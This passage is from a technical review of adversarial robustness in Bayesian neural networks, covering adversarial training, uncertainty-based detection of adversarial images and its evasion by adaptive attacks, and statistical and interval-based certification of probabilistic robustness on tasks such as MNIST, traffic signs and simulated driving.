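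In finite networks, the slopes don't cancel exactly on the manifold either, and even small remaining slopes can be useful to an attacker. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so multiplying all of them by 0.001 doesn't change the attack. In the example with 500 inputs, an average slope of 0.02 per input was enough. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that real networks never reach the limit and nobody has a rigorous way to measure how close a given network is to it.

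Approximate inference makes exact cancellation even less likely. The argument requires the posterior to give equal weight to networks with opposite slopes. A method that explores the area around a single solution may include a network but not its counterpart with the opposite slope, so the average keeps part of the included network's slope.

Even where the average gradient vanishes, the prediction may not be stable, and an attacker can still try random changes. The weights attached to MNIST's black corner pixels keep their symmetric prior, so their contributions to the average slope should roughly cancel. But noise in these pixels makes networks sampled with HMC less accurate, as described earlier. This may explain why random noise did more damage than PGD in Carbone and colleagues' experiment.

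### Adding adversarial training

The most reliable defence for ordinary networks is adversarial training. At each step, the training algorithm attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs. Feng and colleagues write that, after nearly a decade of research, only robustness from this kind of training has held up at standard attack strengths. (Methods with formal guarantees exist too, but they cover much smaller changes.)

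In 2018, Liu and colleagues combined adversarial training with random weights in a method called Adv-BNN. They trained a variational posterior on attacked inputs, hoping the randomness would make the training more effective. Zimmermann replied in 2019 that much of the robustness disappeared when the attacker averaged gradients over weight samples. Feng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the random weights contributed to the remaining robustness, since adversarial training alone might explain it.

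Doan and colleagues reported in 2022 that this kind of training can make the posterior collapse, leaving the weight samples nearly identical. They added a term to the training objective to prevent this. Feng and colleagues object to both methods because replacing the training inputs with attacked ones changes the likelihood, so the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model, and the output spread no longer has its usual meaning.

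Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, respond to this difficulty by making the attacker part of the model. They assume that an attacker turns each input $x$ into an altered input $x'$ with probability $p(x' \mid x, w)$, and that the network sees only $x'$. The posterior becomes

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x'_i}\big[p(y_i \mid x'_i, w)\big],$$

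where the average is over possible attacks on the training input $x_i$. If there is only one possible attack and one setting of the weights, this reduces to ordinary adversarial training. Since the posterior is intractable, they approximate it with variational inference. After training, predictions take no longer than in any other Bayesian network.

An explicit model also lets researchers check whether a posterior exists. In 2018, Ye and Zhu proposed a sampler that alternates between drawing attacked data and drawing weights. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution is consistent with both steps, so the sampler has no valid posterior to draw from. They make no claim about how well the sampler works in practice.

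They tested several versions of their method on MNIST, using attacks that changed each image by a Euclidean distance of 2. Every trained defence in the table except the mixture was trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Defence | No attack | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with random noise added | 96% | 81% | 67% |
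| Mixture of several kinds of attack | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks generated by a second network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Purification at prediction time | 89% | 83% | 81% |

Purification does not change the trained network. For each new input, it averages the network's predictions for the training images that an attacker could have altered to produce that input. This gave the highest accuracy under PGD attacks but lowered accuracy on clean images, and the user has to keep the whole training set available.

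The method also worked for regression. On a dataset of wine ratings, PGD raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error under attack to 6.5, while the method reduced it to 1.1 with the mixture of attacks and 0.9 with attacks from a second network.

The ordinary adversarial training in these comparisons was a weak baseline because it used only one-step attacks. The attacks on MNIST were also milder than those of Feng and colleagues. A perturbation of length 2 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by about 0.07, while changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4.

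Arce and colleagues tested only Bayesian networks, including the undefended one that PGD reduced to 6%. Their results show that training on varied attacks helps, but not whether random weights add to that benefit. Testing this would require training an ordinary network on the same attacks.

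## Can the spread reveal adversarial inputs?

The output spread can reveal many adversarial inputs if the attacker doesn't try to keep it small. In early tests, detectors based on the spread caught most such attacks, but attackers who also tried to keep the spread small usually evaded them. Some attacks evaded the detectors without trying to reduce the spread, because the weight samples all gave the same wrong class a high probability.

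### The idea behind detection

An attack changes pixels in ways not seen in natural images, so the altered image should lie off the data manifold, where the training data hardly constrain the network. Weight samples that give similar outputs on natural images should therefore give different outputs on the altered one. A detector can then simply reject every input whose spread exceeds a threshold.

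Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built such a detector from Monte Carlo dropout. For each image, they ran the network with 50 random dropout patterns and used the variance of the class probabilities as the score. If $s_k(x)$ is the output spread for class $k$, the score is, up to a constant factor,

$$U(x) = \sum_k s_k(x)^2.$$

"Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts" (Feinman et al., 2017) combines two scores to detect adversarial images. The dropout score measures the spread of the network's outputs across dropout samples. The density score measures how close an image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of training images from the predicted class. The density score should catch altered images that are far from the class the network assigns them to, and the dropout score is meant to catch those that lie close to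 it.

The table shows how often an attack raised the dropout score above that of the original image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Many steps, stopping at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Many steps, continuing well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Few pixels changed (JSMA) | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Few pixels changed (Carlini–Wagner) | 98.5% | 92.9% |

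Most of these figures support the idea. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack that continued past the first error lowered the score for 96% of images, although it was not designed to affect the score.

Together, the two scores ranked an attacked image above an ordinary or noisy one with probability 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The density score compensated for the dropout score's failure by reacting to the attack that continued past the first error. But Feinman and colleagues fitted the combined detector to examples of the same attacks, so these results don't show how well it would detect a new attack.

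### Why a confident error has a small spread

The failure on CIFAR-10 happens because probabilities saturate near 0 and 1, as described earlier. Suppose five weight samples give a class log-odds that differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and an attack moves the average without changing these differences.

| Image | Average log-odds of the correct class | Mean probability | Output spread | $U(x)$ for two classes |
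|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.96 | 0.043 | 0.004 |
| At the decision boundary | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Far past the boundary | −8 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.000002 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.02 would reject the image at the boundary and accept the other two. The last image has about a fiftieth of the original's spread, and the network assigns the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

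In this example, the spread on the log-odds is the same in all three rows, so it wouldn't help detect the altered image. A detector needs the weight samples to disagree more about the altered image than about natural ones.

### Early results with other Bayesian methods

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) also found that dropout networks grew more uncertain on attacked images. It described these results as initial and said much more research was needed.

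In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) extended the test to four Bayesian methods, including dropout and mean-field variational inference. They attacked MNIST digits with FGSM and measured mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction, and the share of weight samples that did not predict the most common class. All three measures rose with attack strength. They also rose when the attack came from a separately trained ordinary network.

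Rawat and colleagues used the gradient of the averaged prediction, which avoids an error that weakened several later evaluations. But their attack, FGSM, takes only one step, and they used it only to cause a misclassification, not to lower the uncertainty.

Random noise raised uncertainty about as much as the attack did. Rawat and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks treat attacked images as unlike the training data. It also means that a user can't tell from a high uncertainty score whether an image comes from an attacker or a bad camera. One of the four methods was very confident about random pixels drawn to match the average brightness and variation of MNIST, so even a meaningless image doesn't always get a high score.

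### An attacker who knows about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detectors, including the two scores of Feinman and colleagues. They distinguished attackers who don't know a detector exists from attackers who know exactly how it works.

The dropout score detected most adversarial images when the attacker didn't know about it. With 30 dropout patterns and a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of the images from two older attacks on MNIST and falsely rejected fewer than 1% of ordinary images. It also caught 75% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

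Their first attack targeted the score directly and partly failed. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images, because the score was numerically hard to optimise together with the classification error. They then looked for images that many randomly thinned versions of the network would all assign to the same wrong class, since the spread is small when all versions agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

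The defence did force the attack to make larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68. The larger figure is about 0.13 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, the change had to be about five times as large, but it was still only 1.1, or about 0.02 per colour value, which nobody could see.

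Carlini and Wagner called the dropout detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They reasoned that an attack on a random network has to work on many networks at once. This is harder than fooling one known network, but about as hard as fooling a network whose weights the attacker has never seen, which attackers can do. On MNIST, 90% of the images that defeated one dropout network also defeated another trained on different data. When the changes to the images were 15% larger, 98% did.

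The density score gave no protection on CIFAR-10. For 80% of the test images, the nearest adversarial example had a higher density than the original. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite with other attacks, so whether the score rises or falls depends on the attack.

Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it falsely rejects only 1% of ordinary inputs. Even a 1% false rejection rate can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, and a detector rejects 75% of these and 1% of the rest. It rejects 75 adversarial images and 999 harmless ones, so only 7% of the images it rejects are adversarial.

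### Mutual information on photographs of cats and dogs

Most of this work used small images, but Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, used photographs of cats and dogs to test which measure of uncertainty works best. They expected mutual information to beat entropy, because entropy is also high for ambiguous natural images.

Smith and Gal first tested this expectation on MNIST by blending pairs of digits from different classes. Averaging the pixels gives an image that doesn't look like a real digit. Blending the digits through an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, gives an ambiguous but plausible digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information was clearly higher for the pixel averages. They also showed that the variance of the probabilities is the leading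 term in an expansion of mutual information, which would explain why Feinman and colleagues' score had worked.

For the photographs, they added dropout to the last layers of a 50-layer network and drew 20 weight samples. The detector had to distinguish attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. Under a multi-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 5 out of 255, mutual information ranked an attacked image above an unattacked one with probability 0.73. Entropy scored only 0.07, so the network was nearly always more certain about the attacked image. Under a one-step attack, mutual information scored 0.56, barely better than chance.

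When Smith and Gal explored the images that an autoencoder can produce, they found "holes" in a dropout network's uncertainty, where the network confidently classified meaningless shapes as digits. An attacker could look for such holes. Combining several separately trained dropout networks filled some of them, which suggests that a single dropout network represents only part of the posterior. Smith and Gal also pointed out that mutual information can't exceed entropy, so an attack that produces a confident enough prediction lowers both.

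When Feng and colleagues examined the code behind the photograph experiment, they found three errors:

- The network's normalisation layers were in training mode. In that mode, they rescale each image using statistics from the other images in its batch. Since clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, the detector could use these statistics to tell the groups apart.
- The code cut the pixel values of the noisy images off at 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This destroyed most of their content and left them nearly identical, with very little model uncertainty.
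- The attack software applied softmax twice, which weakened the attack.

The damaged noisy images alone could account for a score like the published one. The score is an average over all the images the detector should accept. If half of these are noisy images that always rank below the attacked ones, and the detector performs at chance on the clean half, the score is $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$.

After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues rejected images in order of uncertainty and tracked the accuracy on the rest. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as they rejected more images, whereas a working detector would have made it rise. Mutual information did no better than total entropy. A stronger attack that also targeted the uncertainty reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector completely.

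### Four Bayesian methods as detectors

Feng and colleagues then tested detection on their own networks, whose accuracy had collapsed under the attacks described in the previous section. Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked. Their measure, *average selective accuracy*, is similar to the selective-prediction score in the *probly* benchmark and averages accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

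If the network classifies all clean images correctly and all attacked ones wrongly, accuracy starts at 50%. Random rejection keeps it there. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the best possible score and 12.5% as the worst, which assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line until half of the images are gone. The actual curve for a perfect detector is $0.5/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share rejected, so the exact limits are

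$$0.5 + 0.5\ln 2 \approx 84.7\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 15.3\%.$$

The table gives the scores in percent. "Error only" is projected gradient descent (PGD) optimized only to cause a wrong prediction, and "error and certainty" is PGD optimized to lower the uncertainty as well. The networks are the small convolutional ones for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and the 18-layer ones for CIFAR-10.

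| Method | MNIST, one step | MNIST, error only | MNIST, error and certainty | FashionMNIST, error and certainty | CIFAR-10, error and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

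(The one-step scores can exceed 84.7% because the network still classifies some of those images correctly.)

Uncertainty looks like a good defence against the one-step attack, as it did for Rawat and colleagues. The three methods that need less computation scored well below chance under PGD, so a user who relied on the uncertainty would have rejected mostly clean images and kept the attacked ones. This happened even when the attacker ignored the uncertainty, as in Feinman and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10. For dropout on MNIST, also targeting the uncertainty didn't lower the score further.

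Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) did much better than the other methods. On MNIST, it stayed above chance under both versions of PGD, so its uncertainty still helped somewhat to identify altered images. On FashionMNIST, it fell to 41.3%, worse than random rejection. A more accurate posterior may therefore make detection harder to defeat, but the evidence comes from one small network, and the attacker estimated the uncertainty from only ten weight samples per step.

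These tests rejected images by total entropy, not by the output spread or mutual information. Feng and colleagues explain that they found "no evidence of an advantage" in using model uncertainty alone. The only comparison they show is the one on cats and dogs, so the detection scores don't directly measure how well the spread would have detected adversarial inputs.

Low entropy limits the spread. With two classes, twice the squared spread can't exceed the mutual information in nats, which can't exceed the total entropy. If an attacker lowers the entropy to 0.01 nats, the spread is at most $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$. A detector could still work below that limit if clean images had much smaller spreads, but Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout variance shows that attackers can target the spread too.

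### Making foreign inputs look familiar

An attacker may also want a network to accept an input that belongs to none of its classes. Bayesian networks are often used to catch such inputs, and Feng and colleagues were the first to test how well this works under attack. They mixed familiar images with equal numbers of foreign ones, which were pictures of clothing for the MNIST networks and photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. The attacker altered only the foreign images and tried only to lower the uncertainty.

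| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.9 | 47.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.9 | 18.0 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 84.1 | 15.5 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

Without an attack, all the methods came close to the best possible score on MNIST. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 networks reached the worst possible score, rejecting practically every familiar image before the first foreign one. HMC was again the most robust method but still scored below chance. Good results on ordinary foreign images therefore do not guarantee good results on foreign images that an attacker has altered.

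### Making familiar inputs look foreign

An attacker can also benefit from making ordinary inputs look uncertain. If a system sends uncertain cases to a person, this can overwhelm the reviewers or get legitimate inputs rejected.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* tested two attacks on a small variational network trained on MNIST. One raised the entropy of the network's predictions for MNIST digits, and the other lowered it for notMNIST letters. Raising entropy was easier. Changes of Euclidean length 0.5, about 0.02 per pixel, made the network so uncertain about the digits that entropy was nearly useless for telling them from letters. Changes of the same size to the letters almost removed the difference in entropy as well. The paper also tested an attack on a deep ensemble.

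In regression, how far an attacker can raise the spread depends on the training data. With 1,000 training points and two independent inputs, the posterior was so narrow that the attack barely changed the predictive variance. When the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, the same attack raised the variance noticeably, because the data left one combination of the weights poorly determined.

The two thermometers from an earlier section illustrate this. The exact spread is 0.45 when both read 1. If an attacker changes the readings to 1.5 and 0.5, their sum stays the same, but the spread rises to

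$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.5^2 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.07.$$

If the two weights have equal means, the prediction doesn't change. The spread should be large here, since the thermometers never disagreed like this in training. But a mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent, so the manipulation would raise its spread only from 0.62 to 0.69.

Attackers don't always need full knowledge of the network. In the same paper's tests on wine-quality data, attacks on the whole predictive distribution remained effective when computed with a different architecture, a third of the training data, or only the seven most predictive of the eleven measurements. Only an attack limited to the seven least predictive measurements lost much of its strength. In a simpler regression test, however, an attacker with different data and a different prior failed to raise the variance at any attack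 strength, so keeping the model secret can sometimes help.

Feng and colleagues also describe a 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises the uncertainty of correct predictions and lowers that of wrong ones. Selective prediction, which rejects uncertain predictions, then discards more correct answers and keeps more errors. The attacker has to know the true labels.

### Training the uncertainty to react to perturbations

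Bayes' rule doesn't require weight samples to disagree about adversarial inputs, so some researchers add that requirement during training. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) starts from an ordinary trained network and replaces its last few layers with several copies, which act as weight samples. The copies share the remaining layers, so the method adds little computation.

The score is the variance of the hidden features across the copies, not of the final outputs. This allows the method to work for tasks such as face recognition, where the system compares features instead of choosing a class. During training, they add uniform random noise to each image and reward disagreement between two randomly chosen copies:

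$$R = \min\big(\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert^2, \gamma\big),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the features from the two copies and $\gamma$ is a cap. Training therefore needs no adversarial examples, and the detector isn't tied to one kind of attack. Deng and colleagues report that this term greatly improves detection. They acknowledge that it moves the result away from the true posterior, so the variance no longer measures only how well the data determine the weights.

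The training reward applies only to random changes, which almost never resemble a deliberate attack. After training, the copies can disagree on typical noisy images but still agree on particular altered ones. Testing for such images requires attacking the feature variance and the prediction together, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout.

*Adversarial Examples Detection With Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also uses values from inside the network. Its detector, BATer, runs an image through a variational network several times and records the distribution of values in selected hidden layers. It then measures how far each distribution is from the one for training images of the predicted class. If an attacker makes the network classify a 7 as a 0, the detector compares the image's hidden values with those of real zeros. A separate classifier uses these distances to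 decide whether the image is adversarial.

Li and colleagues found larger differences between natural and attacked images in a Bayesian network than in an ordinary one with the same architecture. They support this with a proof that, under a linear approximation, random weights can't reduce the distance between an image's outputs before and after an attack. Detection also depends on how much random weights increase the differences between natural images, which the proof doesn't cover.

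BATer did better than earlier detectors on standard attacks. Li and colleagues also tested it against an adaptive attack, one designed with the detector in mind, and describe its performance there as "reasonable". This test is more relevant than most of those in the early work. BATer can reject an altered image even when the weight samples agree completely on it, if the image produces hidden values that are unusual for the predicted class, so it doesn't treat a small spread as a sign of safety.

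*Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) scores each input by its variance across random versions of the network, after choosing the sampling probabilities that make this variance as small as possible. Minimizing the variance helps the attacker in one respect, because it can't raise the score of an altered image whose variance is already small.

Feng and colleagues did not test LiBRe or an earlier detector that adds random noise to the weights, because they consider both to be outside Bayesian inference. Their negative results therefore don't apply directly to such methods.

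### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr proved in 2022 that a perfect detector of altered images would also solve the problem of classifying them correctly, even though rejecting them seems easier. Suppose a detector accepts every clean input and rejects every misclassified input within a distance $\epsilon$ of a clean one, and an attacker moves a clean input by at most $\epsilon/2$. We can classify the result by searching all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, then using the network's answer for that input. The search always succeeds because the original clean input is within range. The input it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the network's answer must be correct.

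The search would take far too long to be a practical defence, so detection could still be easier than classification for real systems. But the proof means that if a detector resists every attack within $\epsilon$, then in principle there is a classifier that resists every attack within $\epsilon/2$. Feng and colleagues conclude that claims of reliable detection need as much scrutiny as claims of robust classification.

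## How can the robustness of a Bayesian network be measured directly?

A direct measure of robustness has to vary both the weights and the input. Output spread measures only the effect of varying the weights, and a failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful input. Several researchers instead estimate or bound the *probabilistic robustness*, the posterior probability that a sampled network keeps its output within set limits for every input in a given region.

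### The probability that a sampled network fails

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, work with the opposite event, failure. The user chooses an input $x^*$, a region $T$ of inputs around it and a limit $\delta$. A sampled network fails if its output changes by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region, so the probability of failure is

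$$p = P_w\big(\text{there is an } x \in T \text{ with } |f(x; w) - f(x^*; w)| > \delta\big),$$

and the probabilistic robustness is $1 - p$. A single bad input is enough for failure, and different networks may fail at different inputs.

In the one-weight model $f(x; w) = wx$, let $x^* = 1$, with an input region from 0.7 to 1.3 and a limit of 1 on the change in output. The largest change is $0.3|w|$, so a sampled network fails if $|w|$ exceeds 3.33. The table applies this test to the four posteriors from the earlier comparison of spread with input stability.

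| Mean of $w$ | Standard deviation of $w$ | Output spread at $x = 1$ | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | almost 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

The two measures rank the top two networks in opposite order. The network with a spread of 0.01 almost certainly fails, while the network with a hundred times that spread fails in about one draw out of 1,100.

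For classifiers, Cardelli and colleagues apply the same definition to the class probabilities. They also define a version in which the network draws its class label at random from those probabilities and fails if the label changes. This version includes data uncertainty, so an ambiguous image counts as unsafe even if changing the input barely affects its probabilities.

### Sampling until the error bound is met

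Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a network of useful size, but it is possible to estimate it, because each weight sample is an ordinary network with fixed weights. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a weight sample from the posterior or its approximation.
2. Verify the resulting fixed network, that is, determine whether any input in the region breaks the limit.
3. Update the number of failures and the number of networks checked.
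4. Compute a confidence interval for $p$, and from it the number of samples needed for the chosen accuracy.
5. Stop if there are enough samples, and otherwise return to step 1.

Since every check ends in either a pass or a failure, the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin. By the Chernoff bound, the observed share of failures is within $\theta$ of $p$ with probability at least $1 - \gamma$ if the number of samples satisfies

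$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2} \ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

Cardelli and colleagues set both $\theta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.075. By the formula, 292 samples then guarantee an error of at most 0.075 with 92.5% confidence, however many weights or pixels there are. When $p$ is close to 0 or 1, a sharper bound lets the algorithm stop after about 170 to 180 samples.

An error of 0.075 is large if failures are dangerous, since the estimate can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 5%. Reducing the error to 0.01 at the same confidence would take about 16,400 samples. The bound also assumes independent samples, but successive samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) are correlated.

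What the result means depends on the method used in step 2. Cardelli and colleagues used a verification method that finds the extreme outputs over the region, and in other experiments they ran gradient-based attacks on each sampled network. Attacks are faster but can miss harmful inputs, which can make the estimate of $p$ too low. The Chernoff bound doesn't cover this error.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

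The verification experiments used a network with 512 hidden units to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. Only a small group of pixels could vary, because the verification method was too slow for whole images. With HMC and variational inference, robustness declined gradually as the region grew or the limit tightened. With Monte Carlo dropout, it dropped sharply from 1 to 0, so either nearly all the sampled networks passed or nearly all failed.

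Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates model uncertainty in these conditions. Beyond the drop, the sampled networks agree with one another in failing.

They then attacked whole images of all ten digits. Dropout networks consistently withstood weak attacks, but HMC held up better against strong ones. On a task with two kinds of traffic sign, an HMC network with about 4.3 million weights was again the most robust, though sometimes less accurate than the others. HMC's accuracy on MNIST was only about 87%, and each sample took five simulation steps, so its approximation was probably far from the exact posterior.

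Checking one image took 120 seconds on average. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of MNIST would take two weeks on one machine.

### Estimating the safety of a self-driving car

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) applied the same sampling bound to a Bayesian network that steers a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network takes a small greyscale camera image and outputs a steering angle. Its last layers have random weights, which the researchers sampled with dropout, variational inference or HMC.

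One measure is *decision confidence*, the share of weight samples whose steering angle is within a set distance of the chosen one. Like the output spread, it is computed on a fixed image, but it can show when the average angle is a bad choice. Suppose half of the samples steer left around an obstacle and the other half steer right. The average angle points straight at the obstacle, and its decision confidence is close to zero because hardly any samples are near it.

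The other measure is the probability that the car stays safe for a whole stretch of driving, estimated as the fraction of simulator runs without an unsafe state. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 runs. This measure is closer to what a passenger cares about, because each steering decision affects the images that the network receives next.

However, the result is an average over simulated conditions rather than a worst case. A dangerous scene that the simulator rarely or never produces will have little or no effect on the estimate. Michelmore and colleagues trained the network only on scenes at noon in clear weather, then used the framework to test it in other weather, in new locations and with noisy observations. They report that the real-time uncertainty measures could help avoid a high percentage of collisions.

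### Guarantees from boxes of weights

The Chernoff bound leaves a small chance that the estimate is wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) remove this chance by verifying whole ranges of weights at once. They draw a weight sample, build a box around it that allows each weight to vary within a margin, and compute output limits that hold for all weights in the box and all inputs in the region. If these limits lie within the safe range, every network in the box is robust. Adding up the posterior probability of such boxes, without counting any overlap twice, gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probabilistic robustness.

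Suppose that $w$ in the one-weight model has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, the inputs again run from 0.7 to 1.3, and outputs from −2 to 2 are safe. A box of 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean contains weights from −1.3 to 1.5. These weights give outputs between −1.69 and 1.95, which are all safe, and they hold 84% of the posterior, so the robustness is at least 0.84. Any weight above 1.6 or below −1.6 gives an unsafe output at $x = 1.3$. These weights hold 11% of the posterior, so the robustness is at most 0.89. The exact value is 0.87.

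For a network with several layers, *interval bound propagation* computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit, one layer at a time. The product of a weight and an input is smallest and largest at the ends of their intervals, so four multiplications give its limits. The algorithm adds up the lower and upper limits of all the products separately, then applies the unit's nonlinear function to both sums.

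The limits are always valid but can be very loose. If two hidden units both output $x$ and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated, so it gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. *Linear bound propagation* replaces the constant limits with linear functions of the inputs and weights, which usually gives tighter limits but takes longer.

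### Robust samples and robust decisions

A user who acts on the predictive mean may care more about *decision robustness* than about individual sampled networks. Decision robustness means that the averaged prediction leads to a safe decision everywhere in the region. It can hold when probabilistic robustness is low and fail when it is higher. Suppose three networks each misclassify one image in the region, and each gets a different image wrong. The probabilistic robustness is zero because all three fail somewhere, but at least two are right about any given image, so the average may be right throughout. Suppose instead that there are two classes, and that 60% of the networks always give the correct class a probability of 0.51 while the rest give it 0.01. The probabilistic robustness is 0.6, but the average probability of the correct class is only 0.31, so the decision is wrong.

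Boxes of weights can also be used to prove that a network's decisions are robust. If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and the correct class has a probability of at least 0.8 throughout them, its average probability is at least $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, even if all other weights give it zero. An upper bound on every class's probability can prove that a network stays uncertain, which is useful against the attacks in the previous section that make images unlike the training data look similar to it. Wicker and colleagues report that a network trained on digits stayed provably uncertain about pictures of clothing for changes of up to 0.06 per pixel.

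### Why large networks are hard to certify

If the weights are independent, the posterior probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for the individual weights. A margin of three standard deviations includes 99.7% of one weight's distribution. But Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the same margin includes less than 8% of the posterior for 1,000 weights. Drawing more boxes hardly helps, since the number required grows exponentially with the number of weights. Wider boxes contain more of the posterior but loosen the limits on the output.

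Batten and colleagues start with a small box and enlarge it until verification fails. A refined version uses gradients to extend the box further for weights that can change without bringing the output closer to an error. For a network with 128 hidden units and changes of up to 0.025 per pixel, the average certified probability on MNIST rose from 26.0% with fixed-size boxes to 58.4% with the refined version. For a network with two layers of 1,024 units, every method certified 0%, even at a radius of 0.001.

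Their comparison also provides some evidence about how the width of the posterior relates to robustness. Six of their MNIST networks had posterior standard deviations of about 0.00001, and two had about 0.001. Under projected gradient descent (PGD) at a radius of 0.05, accuracy was between 0% and 42% for the six networks with narrow posteriors, and 54% and 70% for the two with wide ones. The networks also differed in size and training, so the width may not have caused the difference, but a narrow posterior didn't make a network robust.

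*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patane and colleagues, 2023) tightens the bounds on decision robustness using dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones. It bounds the outputs of successive layers instead of dividing up the space of weights.

### The sizes reached, and a problem with the figures

Wicker and colleagues applied their method to progressively larger inputs. One result in the table comes from the later published version, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2025).

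| Task | Numbers per input | Reported guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 4 | Probabilistic robustness above 0.98 in 74% of 1.8 million regions |
| MNIST digits | 784 | Correct decisions up to a radius of 0.075, on average |
| Two kinds of traffic sign | 2,352 | Correct decisions for 53.8% of images at a radius of 2/255 |
| Chest X-rays (2025) | 16,384 | Informative bounds on decision robustness |

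In the aircraft study, the regions covered every situation the system could meet. About 21% of these regions had a probabilistic robustness below 0.05, although the system's accuracy was 92%. Sharp turns were the least robust recommendations, perhaps because the training data contained fewer examples of them. Computing a single bound took about half a second for the aircraft networks, 25 seconds for a digit and 34 seconds for a traffic sign.

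The 2023 figures need caution, however, because Batten and colleagues found an error in the code for the method's first version, released in 2020. The code combined the boxes' ranges for each weight separately and then multiplied the results. This greatly overstated the guarantees because it included unverified combinations of weights. For example, if one verified box allowed two weights to range from 0 to 1 and another allowed both to range from 1 to 2, the code would also count combinations with one weight below 1 and the other above 1.

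The 2023 figures are also hard to reconcile with their reported settings. For the aircraft networks, Wicker and colleagues give about 5,000 weights, five boxes and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. That margin covers at most 98.8% of each weight's distribution, so by their own formula a box holds less than $10^{-26}$ of the posterior, and five boxes can't certify a probability of 0.98. The same calculation rules out informative bounds for the digits and traffic signs at the stated margins. The HMC results don't have this problem, because the method treats its samples as the complete posterior and verifies each one separately.

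### Training networks that can be certified

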